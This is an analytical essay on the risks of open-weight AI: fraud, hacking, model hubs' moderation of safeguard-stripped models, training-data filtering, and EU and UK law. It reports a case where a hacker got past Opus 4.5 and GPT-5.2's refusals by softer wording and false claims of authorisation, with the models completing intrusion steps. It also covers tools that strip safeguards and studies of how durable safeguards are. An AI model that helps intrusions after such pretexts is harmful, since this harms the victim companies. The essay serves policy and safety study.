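AI may increase fraud a good deal without open AI adding much to the increase. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that many harms come less from openness than from how capable and widely available AI is, since people also misuse closed models on a large scale.

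The main advantage of a private model for criminals is that no provider can notice suspicious use and close the account. This probably matters more to a large criminal operation than to one person with a laptop. The case for concern would be stronger if providers published figures showing that their bans stopped many fraudsters. Voice cloning needs a separate assessment because many families and companies rely on recognizing a caller's voice, and a cloned voice can defeat that check.

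### Advanced hacking

For ordinary break-ins, closed models have also been a good substitute. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS obtained the hacker's working files, which included a résumé with a full name and a link to a LinkedIn profile. The hacker was evidently not an expert and often gave vague instructions, but the models filled in the missing steps.

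In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker got past these flags by using milder language and insisting that the work was authorised. Uren thinks a hacker could now achieve the same level of automation with an open Qwen model running locally. This attack is only one case, but it shows that closed models do not always stop an unskilled attacker.

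Open models add more risk at the most advanced level, because the leading closed laboratories restrict who can use their most capable hacking models. When an open model reaches the same level, everyone gets those abilities. Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned about this in his essay "The Defender's Window" (16 August 2026). *OpenAI Put a Timer on the Defender's Window*, by the security company 7AI, summarises his argument that AI can now automate parts of real attacks and that open models with similar abilities are only months behind the best closed ones, so defenders have limited time to use AI to strengthen their systems.

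Brockman doesn't expect attackers to win in the long run. Brockman's essay suggests that AI could eventually favour defenders by writing extremely secure code, according to McKay (2026) in *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI*. The danger is greatest before defenders have rewritten or repaired their old software, so even a few months' delay could be valuable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes the same case to governments and asks them to help defenders fix weaknesses before the most dangerous abilities become widely available.

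OpenAI's commercial interest is a reasonable ground for suspicion, and one Hacker News user, satvikpendem, interpreted warnings about Chinese open models as part of a campaign to have them banned in the United States. But this suspicion has no bearing on whether Brockman is right. The attacks of autumn 2026 suggest that open tools do add risk here. The amount is uncertain, because some attackers used stolen or resold access to closed models and could have continued without open ones.

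### A release that nobody can take back

UK AISI, the institute that measured how far open models trail closed ones, recognises that open-weight systems are essential to open research, but warns that they can spread harmful abilities "rapidly and irreversibly" and that people can remove their safeguards quickly and cheaply. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports a similar argument from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers can no longer revoke or update a model's weights once they release them.

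The argument for caution is strong when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, because a developer who publishes the weights too early can't make the model closed again. A developer who waits too long loses some months of benefit but can still publish the weights later. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

Irreversibility also has benefits, as for the forum members who wanted a model that no company could change or withdraw. It doesn't make every release dangerous, since a permanent copy of a weak model is harmless. The argument from irreversibility also applies only to future releases, because a ban on Qwen today would not remove the existing copies.

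How long the danger lasts depends on the type of misuse. An old hacking model becomes less dangerous as companies fix the flaws it can exploit, but an old image generator can still make a convincing fake of someone's face.

Developers can delay releasing a model's weights, which is irreversible, without ruling it out. Thinking Machines proposes starting with monitored access for a limited group, then widening access and letting people fine-tune the model on the company's own servers. It would release the weights only if the evidence from these stages supported doing so. The company admits it has not yet worked out what evidence should be enough to move to the next stage.

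### Openness as a defence

The best-known recent defence of open models is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. Microsoft organised the letter, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, and it had 235 signatories by early August. People associate it with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who shared it in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026).

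The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that a ban is the wrong response because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. Open weights also let organisations control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. In the version published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories add that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, while open models let many more people find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

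The argument about defenders has good support. Hugging Face's investigators turned to an open model when the safeguards of closed ones interfered with their work. But defenders don't always need public weights to get access to a capable model. A closed lab could give approved security teams a version with fewer safeguards. That might satisfy large companies, but the clinic's two developers would probably be among the last to be approved.

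The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects that the safety benefits of many people inspecting a program mostly don't apply to weights. Nobody can find and correct a mistake by reading billions of numbers the way a programmer can by reading code. Outside researchers have still learned a lot from open weights. Thinking Machines mentions these researchers' discovery that training a model to refuse often affects little more than the first few words of its answer. But this discovery also helps people who want to remove the safeguards, and a developer who fixes the problem can't make anyone replace an old copy.

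The signatories have commercial interests, as OpenAI does. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a leading closed model. OpenAI and Google signed later. Thezvi concluded that the letter was so vague that they gave up nothing by signing it. Someone can also agree with both the letter and Brockman by opposing a ban on open models while wanting more time before the most dangerous ones are released.

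### Resilience and delay

Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for everyone being able to run one on a desktop computer. Uren wants them to concentrate on securing their own systems and those of private companies. Thinking Machines also treats security as the first layer of defence, which means helping individual organisations fix weaknesses early or catch attacks in progress.

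This argument has considerable merit, because better security protects an organisation whichever model an attacker uses and doesn't depend on cooperation from foreign laboratories. Before the current generation of models, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* that some measures work better when applied closer to the victims than to the model. They also warned that licensing and liability for downstream harm would probably hurt open developers most.

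Laboratories may be able to slow the spread of these models, even if nobody can stop it. Only a few can train an open model near the frontier, and Z.ai chose to delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Delay also helps society become more resilient, since a hospital, for example, needs time to replace old software. Tse and colleagues similarly judge the danger of a release partly by how well society can withstand it. On this view, a model too dangerous to publish today might be acceptable in a year.

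Resilience helps less against sexual deepfakes. A company can install an update before an attack, but a woman has no comparable way to prevent someone from making a deepfake of her. Websites can remove the pictures, but usually only after somebody has shared them.

### Does the argument apply to general-purpose libraries?

Nearly all of this debate concerns model weights. A library such as PyTorch also makes harmful systems easier to build, but it does the same for every other AI system. Closed laboratories use it too, including OpenAI, which made PyTorch its standard library in 2020. Restricting it would therefore disrupt the companies whose closed models are supposed to be the safer alternative, along with universities and AI safety researchers.

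Open tools benefit far more users than any one model does. Smith and colleagues mention that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has more than 3.5 billion downloads. Nobody could know in advance which of those downloads would contribute to a crime, and if access were restricted, criminals could keep using old copies or switch to another library.

A software library doesn't contain dangerous knowledge. Someone can test whether GLM-5.3 can build an attack on a browser, but PyTorch can't do anything like that until someone supplies a trained model. The tests and thresholds that researchers have proposed for weights therefore don't apply to a general-purpose library.

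The argument applies better to more specialised software. Runtimes such as Ollama are general tools, but they make it easy for people without technical skills to use a model whose safeguards someone else has removed. ARTEX is much more specialised, because its developer built it to break into networks. A program that automatically removes safeguards also has a narrow purpose, though safety researchers may need one to test how robust those safeguards are. For such tools, as for models, researchers can ask what the tool lets people do, who couldn't do it before, and what defenders would lose without it.

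Software maintainers also keep some influence over a program after releasing it, unlike the publisher of a finished set of weights. Anyone can keep an old copy of a runtime, but new models often need a newer version, so most people continue to install updates from the original project, and its maintainers can use those updates to change what the program does. They can't stop someone from copying the code and maintaining a separate version, though, and people were still setting up ARTEX after its developer had taken it down.

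## What can model hubs and tool makers do about misuse?

A model hub can take a file off its website in minutes, which gives it more direct control over that file than the maintainers of a runtime have over copies of their program. But it has to decide which of three million models to remove. Tool makers can change how their software behaves when first installed, and model developers can decide what a model learns before anyone downloads it.

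### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face wrote its first detailed content rules after a scandal. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a language model on a dataset of more than 130 million posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan, had a chatbot based on it post 30,000 messages there, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. The company improvised its response, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023). Its chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let casual visitors try it. Staff then looked for a way to restrict it to researchers, couldn't find one, and blocked it.

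Hugging Face's current policy bans all sexual material involving minors. Before uploading a model, users must also take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that it could generate such material or promote terrorism, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas also quotes a ban on content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove content that breaks these rules or close the user's account.

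Gorwa and Veale point out that a hub can judge a model by what its maker intended, by what people have done with it, or by what it could do. Intention is the easiest to check because uploaders often state it in the title, but they can change the title. Evidence of misuse seldom reaches the hub because people run the files elsewhere. Judging a model by its abilities takes expert testing, and a strict rule based on abilities would also ban the original GLM-5.3.

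Broad rules can hurt honest security researchers, as GitHub found in 2021. It removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email server software. Researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available, and they objected to the removal, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then drafted a ban on tools that support active attacks, asked its users for comments, and settled on a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in an attack.

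### 6,500 models and one removal

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024. Searching by tag misses many of these models. Garcia and colleagues, who used more search terms and counted compressed copies, had already found about 12,000 by March.

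Hugging Face's rules don't clearly forbid models that answer every question, because such models aren't necessarily designed for attacks. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader kept a similar version on the site without the advertisement, and claimed it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Another uploader described a GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive security and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. That description seems to break the rule on malicious code. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and left the others, so nobody outside the company knows whether it was applying a rule or responding to a complaint.

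Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that removes safeguards automatically, says it merely turns a model into an "answering machine". According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), he also claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that defenders find these models useful, but sees a difference between a criminal altering a model alone and a popular website offering the result to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, a researcher whose work helped explain how refusals arise inside a model, wants ways to customise models without removing every restriction.

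A hub could look for unlabelled models that lack safeguards using a method from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025). The researchers built a network linking models to their training datasets, copies and mergers. Starting from a few models known to have no safeguards, a program estimated which others were likely to have none. Hugging Face already records these links, though uploaders can leave them out. Somebody would also have to check the results. If the program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of three million models, and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, clearing them would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

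Model hubs don't always remove harmful models they know about. In July 2025, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the publication Transformer, listed models for making sexual deepfakes, including deepfakes of teenage celebrities. Transformer's reporters sent Hugging Face the models' addresses. The company removed some of the models but not all, and it didn't ban the people who had uploaded the most.

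The reporting system can also discourage victims from coming forward. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* policy, reporting a repository opens a public discussion about it. This lets a developer answer an unfair accusation, but a woman who reports an adapter that generates nude images of her would draw attention to it. The policy also offers an email address for complaints.

### Gates and search rankings

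Hugging Face often prefers milder measures than removal. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it would intervene in disputes between users and developers "only when necessary". When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers showing it less prominently, asking the developer to make it private, or requiring users to request access.

A gated model requires users to log in, accept its terms and share their contact details before downloading it. The model's developer can let everyone through automatically or approve each request. Meta went further with Llama 2 and admitted only people whose email addresses were on its own list. For honest developers, gating usually means a few minutes' delay and adding an access key to their scripts, but a little-known two-person company may wait longer or get no answer.

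Gorwa and Veale suggest that such a gate may be "friction theatre", since the hub doesn't verify the contact details. It also fails as soon as one approved person posts the file elsewhere. The person who runs the gate may even be the one who removed the model's safeguards. The GLM-5.3 version that stayed online in October had a gate of this kind, and users only had to accept its conditions.

Lowering a model's rank keeps casual visitors from finding it, but not people who have the link. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* records that Hugging Face reserves the right to do this. An independent developer might never notice that a hub had lowered their model's rank by mistake, because most models get few downloads anyway.

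The hub has the most control over Spaces, because these apps run on its own computers. It could check every request and picture, or switch an app off for all its users. Checking would slow legitimate apps slightly and block some harmless pictures, but it would prevent more nudification than hiding a download link, since many people who use a Space can't run the model themselves.

### Why copies outlive removals

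When Hugging Face deletes a repository, new downloads from that address fail, but anyone who already has the model file can keep using it, compress it or upload it again under another name. Existing copies still work because a runtime doesn't need the hub's permission to load a model.

Hubs can block exact copies of files they have removed. They keep each removed file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, and reject uploads that match. But any change to a file gives it a different hash, so a model compressed by ordinary quantization will pass the check, even if the person who compressed it wasn't trying to hide anything.

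Speed therefore matters a great deal. Suppose each person who downloads a model has a 1 per cent chance of uploading it somewhere else. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 10 per cent after 10 downloads, 63 per cent after 100 and almost certain after 1,000. The 1 per cent is invented, and people copy a file more eagerly when they expect its removal. Still, the calculation shows why a hub that waits for a journalist's email has usually waited too long.

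Some people also build systems that no company can moderate. Gorwa and Veale describe Shoggoth, a marketplace launched in 2023 on peer-to-peer software that passes files directly between users' computers. Few small developers would want to depend on such a site, but it can enable misuse by keeping just one working copy of a model available.

Removal can still reduce misuse by people who rely on convenience. About 30 per cent of the applications that Garcia and colleagues counted used one family of models in Ollama's catalogue that have had their safeguards removed. If Ollama removed that family, the installation instructions for those applications would stop working. Their developers could point to a copy elsewhere, but many small projects have no maintainer.

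### Civitai and the payment companies

From 2023, Civitai had rules against sexual pictures of real people, but it relied on uploaders to say when a model depicted a real person. Gorwa and Veale quote a user who spent an hour downloading models of celebrities when enforcement began to tighten, and who resolved to save everything promptly in future.

Payment companies had more influence on Civitai than critics did, because it needed them to charge its customers. Under pressure from these companies, Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban all models of real people. It then deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media. It gave uploaders a short time to save their work, and users organised on the chat service Discord to archive as much as they could.

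The roughly 5,000 models that users re-uploaded to Hugging Face were at most about a tenth of those deleted. This suggests that the ban made thousands of less popular models harder to get, including many models of people who weren't famous. Harm probably fell by less than nine-tenths, because volunteers had reason to save the most popular models first and may have uploaded others to sites that journalists didn't search.

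Payment companies aren't accountable to the victims or the artists, though, and a company that wants to avoid trouble may refuse legal work as well. An honest artist who sells adapters can lose an income because of other people's uploads. The threat of cutting off payments is also weaker against a site that charges nothing.

### Scanning for malware

Malware scans protect people who download a model and place almost no burden on honest developers. Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI on these scans and shows users the results before they download a file, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

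An early scan by the security company JFrog flagged around 100 models. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about a fifth of them could give an attacker remote access to the user's computer, and that 95 per cent used PyTorch. Security researchers may have uploaded some as tests. Another team found a flaw in one of the hub's security features.

Scans can miss attacks like the fake OpenAI repository, whose malware was on another website. Hubs need to rescan a model after every change, since an attacker can alter it after people have begun downloading it. Even a perfect scanner wouldn't flag a model whose safeguards have been removed, because the model works as described.

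### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia may soon make most of these decisions. On 3 September 2026, it announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The price includes $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to $1 billion in stock to keep the staff (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*).

Huang promised that the hub would support every developer's models and let users choose any cloud service and any maker's chips. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. According to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026), Reuters relied on two people familiar with the matter, and CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry. The inquiry runs alongside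 a years-long investigation of Nvidia's wider business, according to Hess (2026) in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*.

By late October the department had not publicly issued a second request, the formal demand for documents that usually begins an in-depth merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

Nvidia's promises cover the choice of models and hardware, but not the order of search results, the price of storage or the rules for removing a model. Nvidia is the largest contributor of models to the hub, so it would be ranking its own work against its competitors'. It could also test new features on its own chips first, without requiring anyone to buy those chips. A hub's owner can also see which models other companies are trying, which would interest Nvidia because it sells chips to most of them.

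A similar worry arose when Nvidia bought SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. Specialists feared losing open access, which Nvidia promised to maintain, according to *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (华尔街见闻, 2026). The Justice Department has examined that purchase too.

A rich owner could also improve moderation. Huang says Nvidia can help with safety and model evaluation, and even a large team of reviewers would cost little compared with the purchase price. Nvidia profits when people run more models, which gives it a reason to avoid strict rules. But it also has a reputation to protect, and politicians would find it an easier target than a start-up.

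Removing a model from a hub fails because people can easily copy it. Easy copying would also protect small developers if a hub had a bad owner, because they could download the models they depend on and move to another hub. Moving would still be a nuisance, since so many scripts fetch files from Hugging Face by name.

### Safer defaults in the software

Tool makers can prevent many accidents by choosing safer default settings. Ollama could refuse connections from other computers until the owner sets a password, and its Docker package could start in private mode, as the standard installation does. Similarly, since 2016, the database program Redis has answered only requests from the same machine if its owner leaves it open to the network without a password.

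The clinic's developers would need a few minutes to create a password and add it to their application. The change would mainly protect new servers, which usually run a recent version, because few owners of existing servers install updates. It would not stop fraudsters, who can work just as well on a private server.

PyTorch made a similar change in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Its standard loading command now accepts only weights and a few simple kinds of data unless the programmer turns the restriction off. This blocks most attacks that hide code in a pickle file. It also broke some older scripts, and a programmer in a hurry may fix them by turning the restriction off. The restriction was optional in earlier versions, where researchers found a flaw that let a malicious file run code even when it was on.

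Warnings take even less effort to add. A runtime could show the user when a copy's chat template differs from the original developer's, which would have exposed the hidden instructions in the malicious models that Düzgün found. But people soon learn to click through warnings they see every day, so tool makers have to save them for unusual cases.

Agent frameworks could ask for a person's approval before deleting files or sending data, and keep a log. A criminal can delete these checks from open code, so they mainly protect honest users from mistakes and prompt injection. Default settings would have made little difference with ARTEX, because its users wanted it to break into networks.

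### Licences that forbid certain uses

Some developers try to prevent misuse through licences. OpenRAIL licences let anyone use and change a model but forbid certain purposes, such as predicting who will commit crimes. Hugging Face promoted these licences, and their share of its repositories rose from 0.5 per cent in September 2022 to nearly 10 per cent four months later, according to figures that Gorwa and Veale cite.

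To enforce such a licence, its owner has to find out that someone is breaking it, identify them, prove what happened and pay for a lawsuit. Self-hosting makes violations very hard to detect, and criminals don't worry much about breach of contract. Even a well-known company can struggle to enforce its licence. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

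Honest developers take licence terms more seriously than people who intend misuse, and they bear most of the burden. The licence of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, forbids using it to provide medical advice. If a clinic wanted to use BLOOM to tell patients how long to fast before a blood test, its lawyer would have to decide whether that counts as medical advice. Developers who combined two models would have to comply with both licences.

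Licences can also give a hub a pretext for removing something. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its stated reason was that the licence of some underlying software banned political uses. GitHub had received a request in 2021 to remove similar programs, and many remained accessible from Europe. Gorwa and Veale conclude that requiring hubs to enforce these licences leads to more expensive and less consistent content moderation.

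A licence that restricts use can help when the offender is an identifiable company, or when a forbidden derivative is on the hub, where staff can see it. But software with such restrictions doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and other projects may refuse to include the code.

### Filtering the training data

Most open-weight models can do harmful things but are trained to refuse. Removing the refusals leaves the harmful abilities intact. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, with its safety restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

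A more durable approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and for some of the models they then used a classifier to select which of these to discard. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

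The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. They kept most of this protection even when the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. Safeguards added after training failed at least ten times sooner.

A filtered model could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an agent with a search engine might find what the model never learned. The experiment used fairly small models and covered only one subject. Hacking knowledge would be much harder to filter out, because a model needs many of the same skills to write and repair ordinary software.

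Shilov and colleagues reported a related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025). Filters make mistakes, and labelling every document correctly is expensive. During training, the method steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into a small set of its parameters, which the developer then deletes. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an earlier removal method. But the researchers tested a model of about 250 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, and used biology as the stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The result may not hold for a model thousands of times larger.

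Developers have tried to protect finished models as well. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that their safeguards could withstand thousands of steps of training meant to remove them. Qi and colleagues soon showed, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, that small changes to the test could make such protection look much weaker, so a safeguard that passes its developers' own tests may still fail against other attackers.

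It makes sense to have outsiders test models before release, while the developer can still hold them back. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (August 2026) recommends measuring how well a model's safeguards resist removal before publishing its weights. According to the paper, developers currently measure safety privately, against their own standards. A poor result wouldn't always justify keeping a model closed, since removing the safeguards from a weak model doesn't make it powerful.

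These safeguards cost small developers little, because the laboratory that trains the model pays for them. But a filtered model might be useless to a developer who needs the missing knowledge, such as a vaccine start-up, and a model that resists hostile fine-tuning may also be hard to fine-tune for legitimate purposes.

Companies that make image generators face a similar trade-off. In 2022, Stability AI removed most sexual pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Many users complained about the results and stayed with the older version, which they already had. Filtering can protect the public only if people choose the filtered model over the old one, which they might do if it is so much better that they accept its gaps.

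### Free safety tools for small teams

A small team can now get several safety tools for free. In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against rules the developer writes. The clinic's developers could write that staff may ask about any patient in their care but may not request a prescription for themselves. The model takes the rules and a message as input and outputs a verdict with its reasoning. The developers can change the rules by editing the text, without retraining the model.

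OpenAI warns that this takes more time and computing power than an ordinary filter, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate. The smaller version needs about 16 GB of memory. Granite already uses 9 or 10 GB of the clinic's 24 GB card, plus memory for its conversations, so the developers would need a second card or a smaller filter.

They would also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose five of the clinic's 6,600 monthly questions break the rules. A filter that catches 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else would raise about 70 alarms, only four of them correct. Somebody would have to read all 70, or the assistant would refuse about 66 reasonable questions a month.

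OpenAI worked on gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, a non-profit that launched in February 2025 with $27 million from technology companies and foundations. ROOST adapts safety software that large platforms built for themselves and gives it away. Its Osprey program, which came from the chat service Discord, applies rules to a stream of user activity to spot abuse. Another program, Coop, gives reviewers a queue of flagged content to decide on. A start-up that lets strangers generate and share pictures needs something like this from its first day, but the clinic, with thirty known users, can manage with a log that someone checks weekly.

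AISI released Inspect, a free evaluation library, in May 2024. A developer supplies the questions, the steps the model should take and a way of scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the test and records every response. The clinic's 200 questions would cost about $2 to run on the commercial service from the earlier comparison. Inspect also comes with a large collection of ready-made tests, including some for dangerous abilities, but it can't identify risks specific to the clinic that the developers forgot to test.

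Nobody seems to have published a count of the small developers who use these tools, and download counts are too unreliable to provide one. The closest evidence about them is AI Forensics' audit of image-editing Spaces. Hardly any of these apps showed any sign of checking their output, although Stable Diffusion had come with a free filter since 2022. Evidently, making a filter free isn't enough to get developers to use it. If Hugging Face switched on a filter by default for every image app it hosts, developers would have to make an effort to remove it.

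## What does the law ask of those who publish open tools?

Lawmakers can require safeguards that developers don't add voluntarily, but they first have to decide whom to regulate. A fake nude picture may involve a general library such as Diffusers, an image generator from a large company, an adapter made for undressing people, and the person who asked for the picture. Regulating the library would affect everyone who builds image software, while a rule for the person who made the picture affects almost nobody else but usually applies only after the harm.

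The European Union regulates models and products and exempts much free software. Britain has no general AI law, but it has made it a crime to supply certain harmful tools. The United States mostly punishes harmful acts and leaves much of the rest to the states. None of the three regulates a general-purpose library such as PyTorch merely because criminals can use it.

### The EU's exemptions for open source

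Article 2(12) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that developers release under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, or anything that Article 5 bans. Article 50's transparency duties, such as marking generated pictures as artificial, also still apply. PyTorch probably isn't an AI system, because it produces nothing until someone supplies a trained model.

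Article 25(4) requires a company that sells a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of its parts, so that the company can get the information and help it needs to comply. People who publish tools or components under an open licence don't have to sign one. The volunteers who maintain llama.cpp can therefore ignore a medical-device maker's questionnaire, but the device maker then has to test and document their software itself. General-purpose models don't get this exemption. A firm of two developers that built a high-risk product on Granite would apparently need an agreement with IBM, which might have little reason to negotiate with such a small firm.

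Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets four main duties for the developer of a general-purpose model: write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) removes the first two if the licence is open and the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. The European Commission's guidelines define "open" narrowly. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires very large companies to ask for permission, as Llama 3.2's does. Developers can also lose the exemption by charging for the model.

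Even a fully open licence doesn't remove these two duties if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

A common estimate of the operations used in training is

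6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was about as capable, but it uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it has to justify doing so.

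### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

In July 2025 the Commission explained in the same guidelines who counts as a model's provider. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. By the formula above, training an 8.79-billion-parameter Granite model on 15 trillion tokens took 7.9 × 10²³ operations, so IBM is the provider of a general-purpose model.

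Someone who modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Even then, the new provider has to document only the changes.

The clinic's developers would be far below this threshold. If their 500 example answers averaged 1,000 tokens and they trained on each three times, they would use 1.5 million tokens. A third of Granite's original training is 5 trillion tokens, more than three million times as much. If the computing power used to train the original model is unknown, the guidelines set the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at a third of 10²³ operations. That would still allow about 630 billion tokens of fine-tuning on a model of Granite's size.

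The rule exempts nearly every small developer, but it also exempts people who remove safeguards. Altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests takes very little computing power, and some methods involve no training. A person who publishes such a model therefore doesn't become its provider under the guidelines, even if the model is now much more dangerous, because the test is based on the computing power used for the change, regardless of its effect.

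Developers who sell a product have separate duties. The clinic's developers are the providers of their assistant even though IBM made the model. If the assistant recommended treatment and became a medical device that needed outside approval, it would also be a high-risk system under the AI Act.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledged that this delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It postponed the rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality-management system, previously available only to the very smallest.

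The same regulation added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives their starting date as 2 December 2026. Article 2(12) doesn't exempt anything banned by Article 5, so the bans also cover systems released under an open licence.

The bans cover systems intended for these purposes and can also cover general image software. According to the regulation's recitals, which explain the law and guide courts in reading it, a provider may not release a system if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of misuse.

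This rule is hard to apply to open releases. The provider has to consider how people might get around the safeguards "without significant technical modification". Retraining a model on sexual pictures would surely count as significant, but deleting the line of code that calls a filter might not, and Stable Diffusion's users could do that from the start. If courts treat such a deletion as trivial, developers of open image generators will have to rely on safeguards inside the model. The recitals allow some flexibility, because what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse depends on how the developer released the system, with open-source release given as an example.

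An adapter on a hub may fall outside the AI Act's new bans, which apply to systems rather than models. A model becomes a system only when it has other parts, such as an interface. An adapter has no interface of its own, but a Space that runs the adapter is much more clearly a system. The rules for providers cover only tools supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even for free, so a hobbyist who uploads a finished program may also fall outside them. National criminal law can still apply to both the hobbyist and the person who uploads an adapter.

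### Britain's offences aimed at tools

Two offences in Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* apply to a "thing", a much broader term than "system". It includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so it plainly covers an adapter.

Under one law, in force since 29 June 2026, it is a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a thing for use as a generator of intimate pictures of people. The maximum sentence is three years. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused had done so. An uploader who avoids the word "nude" can still be guilty if the sample pictures make the purpose obvious. The accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police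 guidance on the offence in October.

The other offence, under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, is making, adapting, possessing or supplying a thing "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. Because possession is enough, someone who downloads an adapter trained on Olivia's pictures would commit a crime before generating anything. People have a defence if they didn't know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

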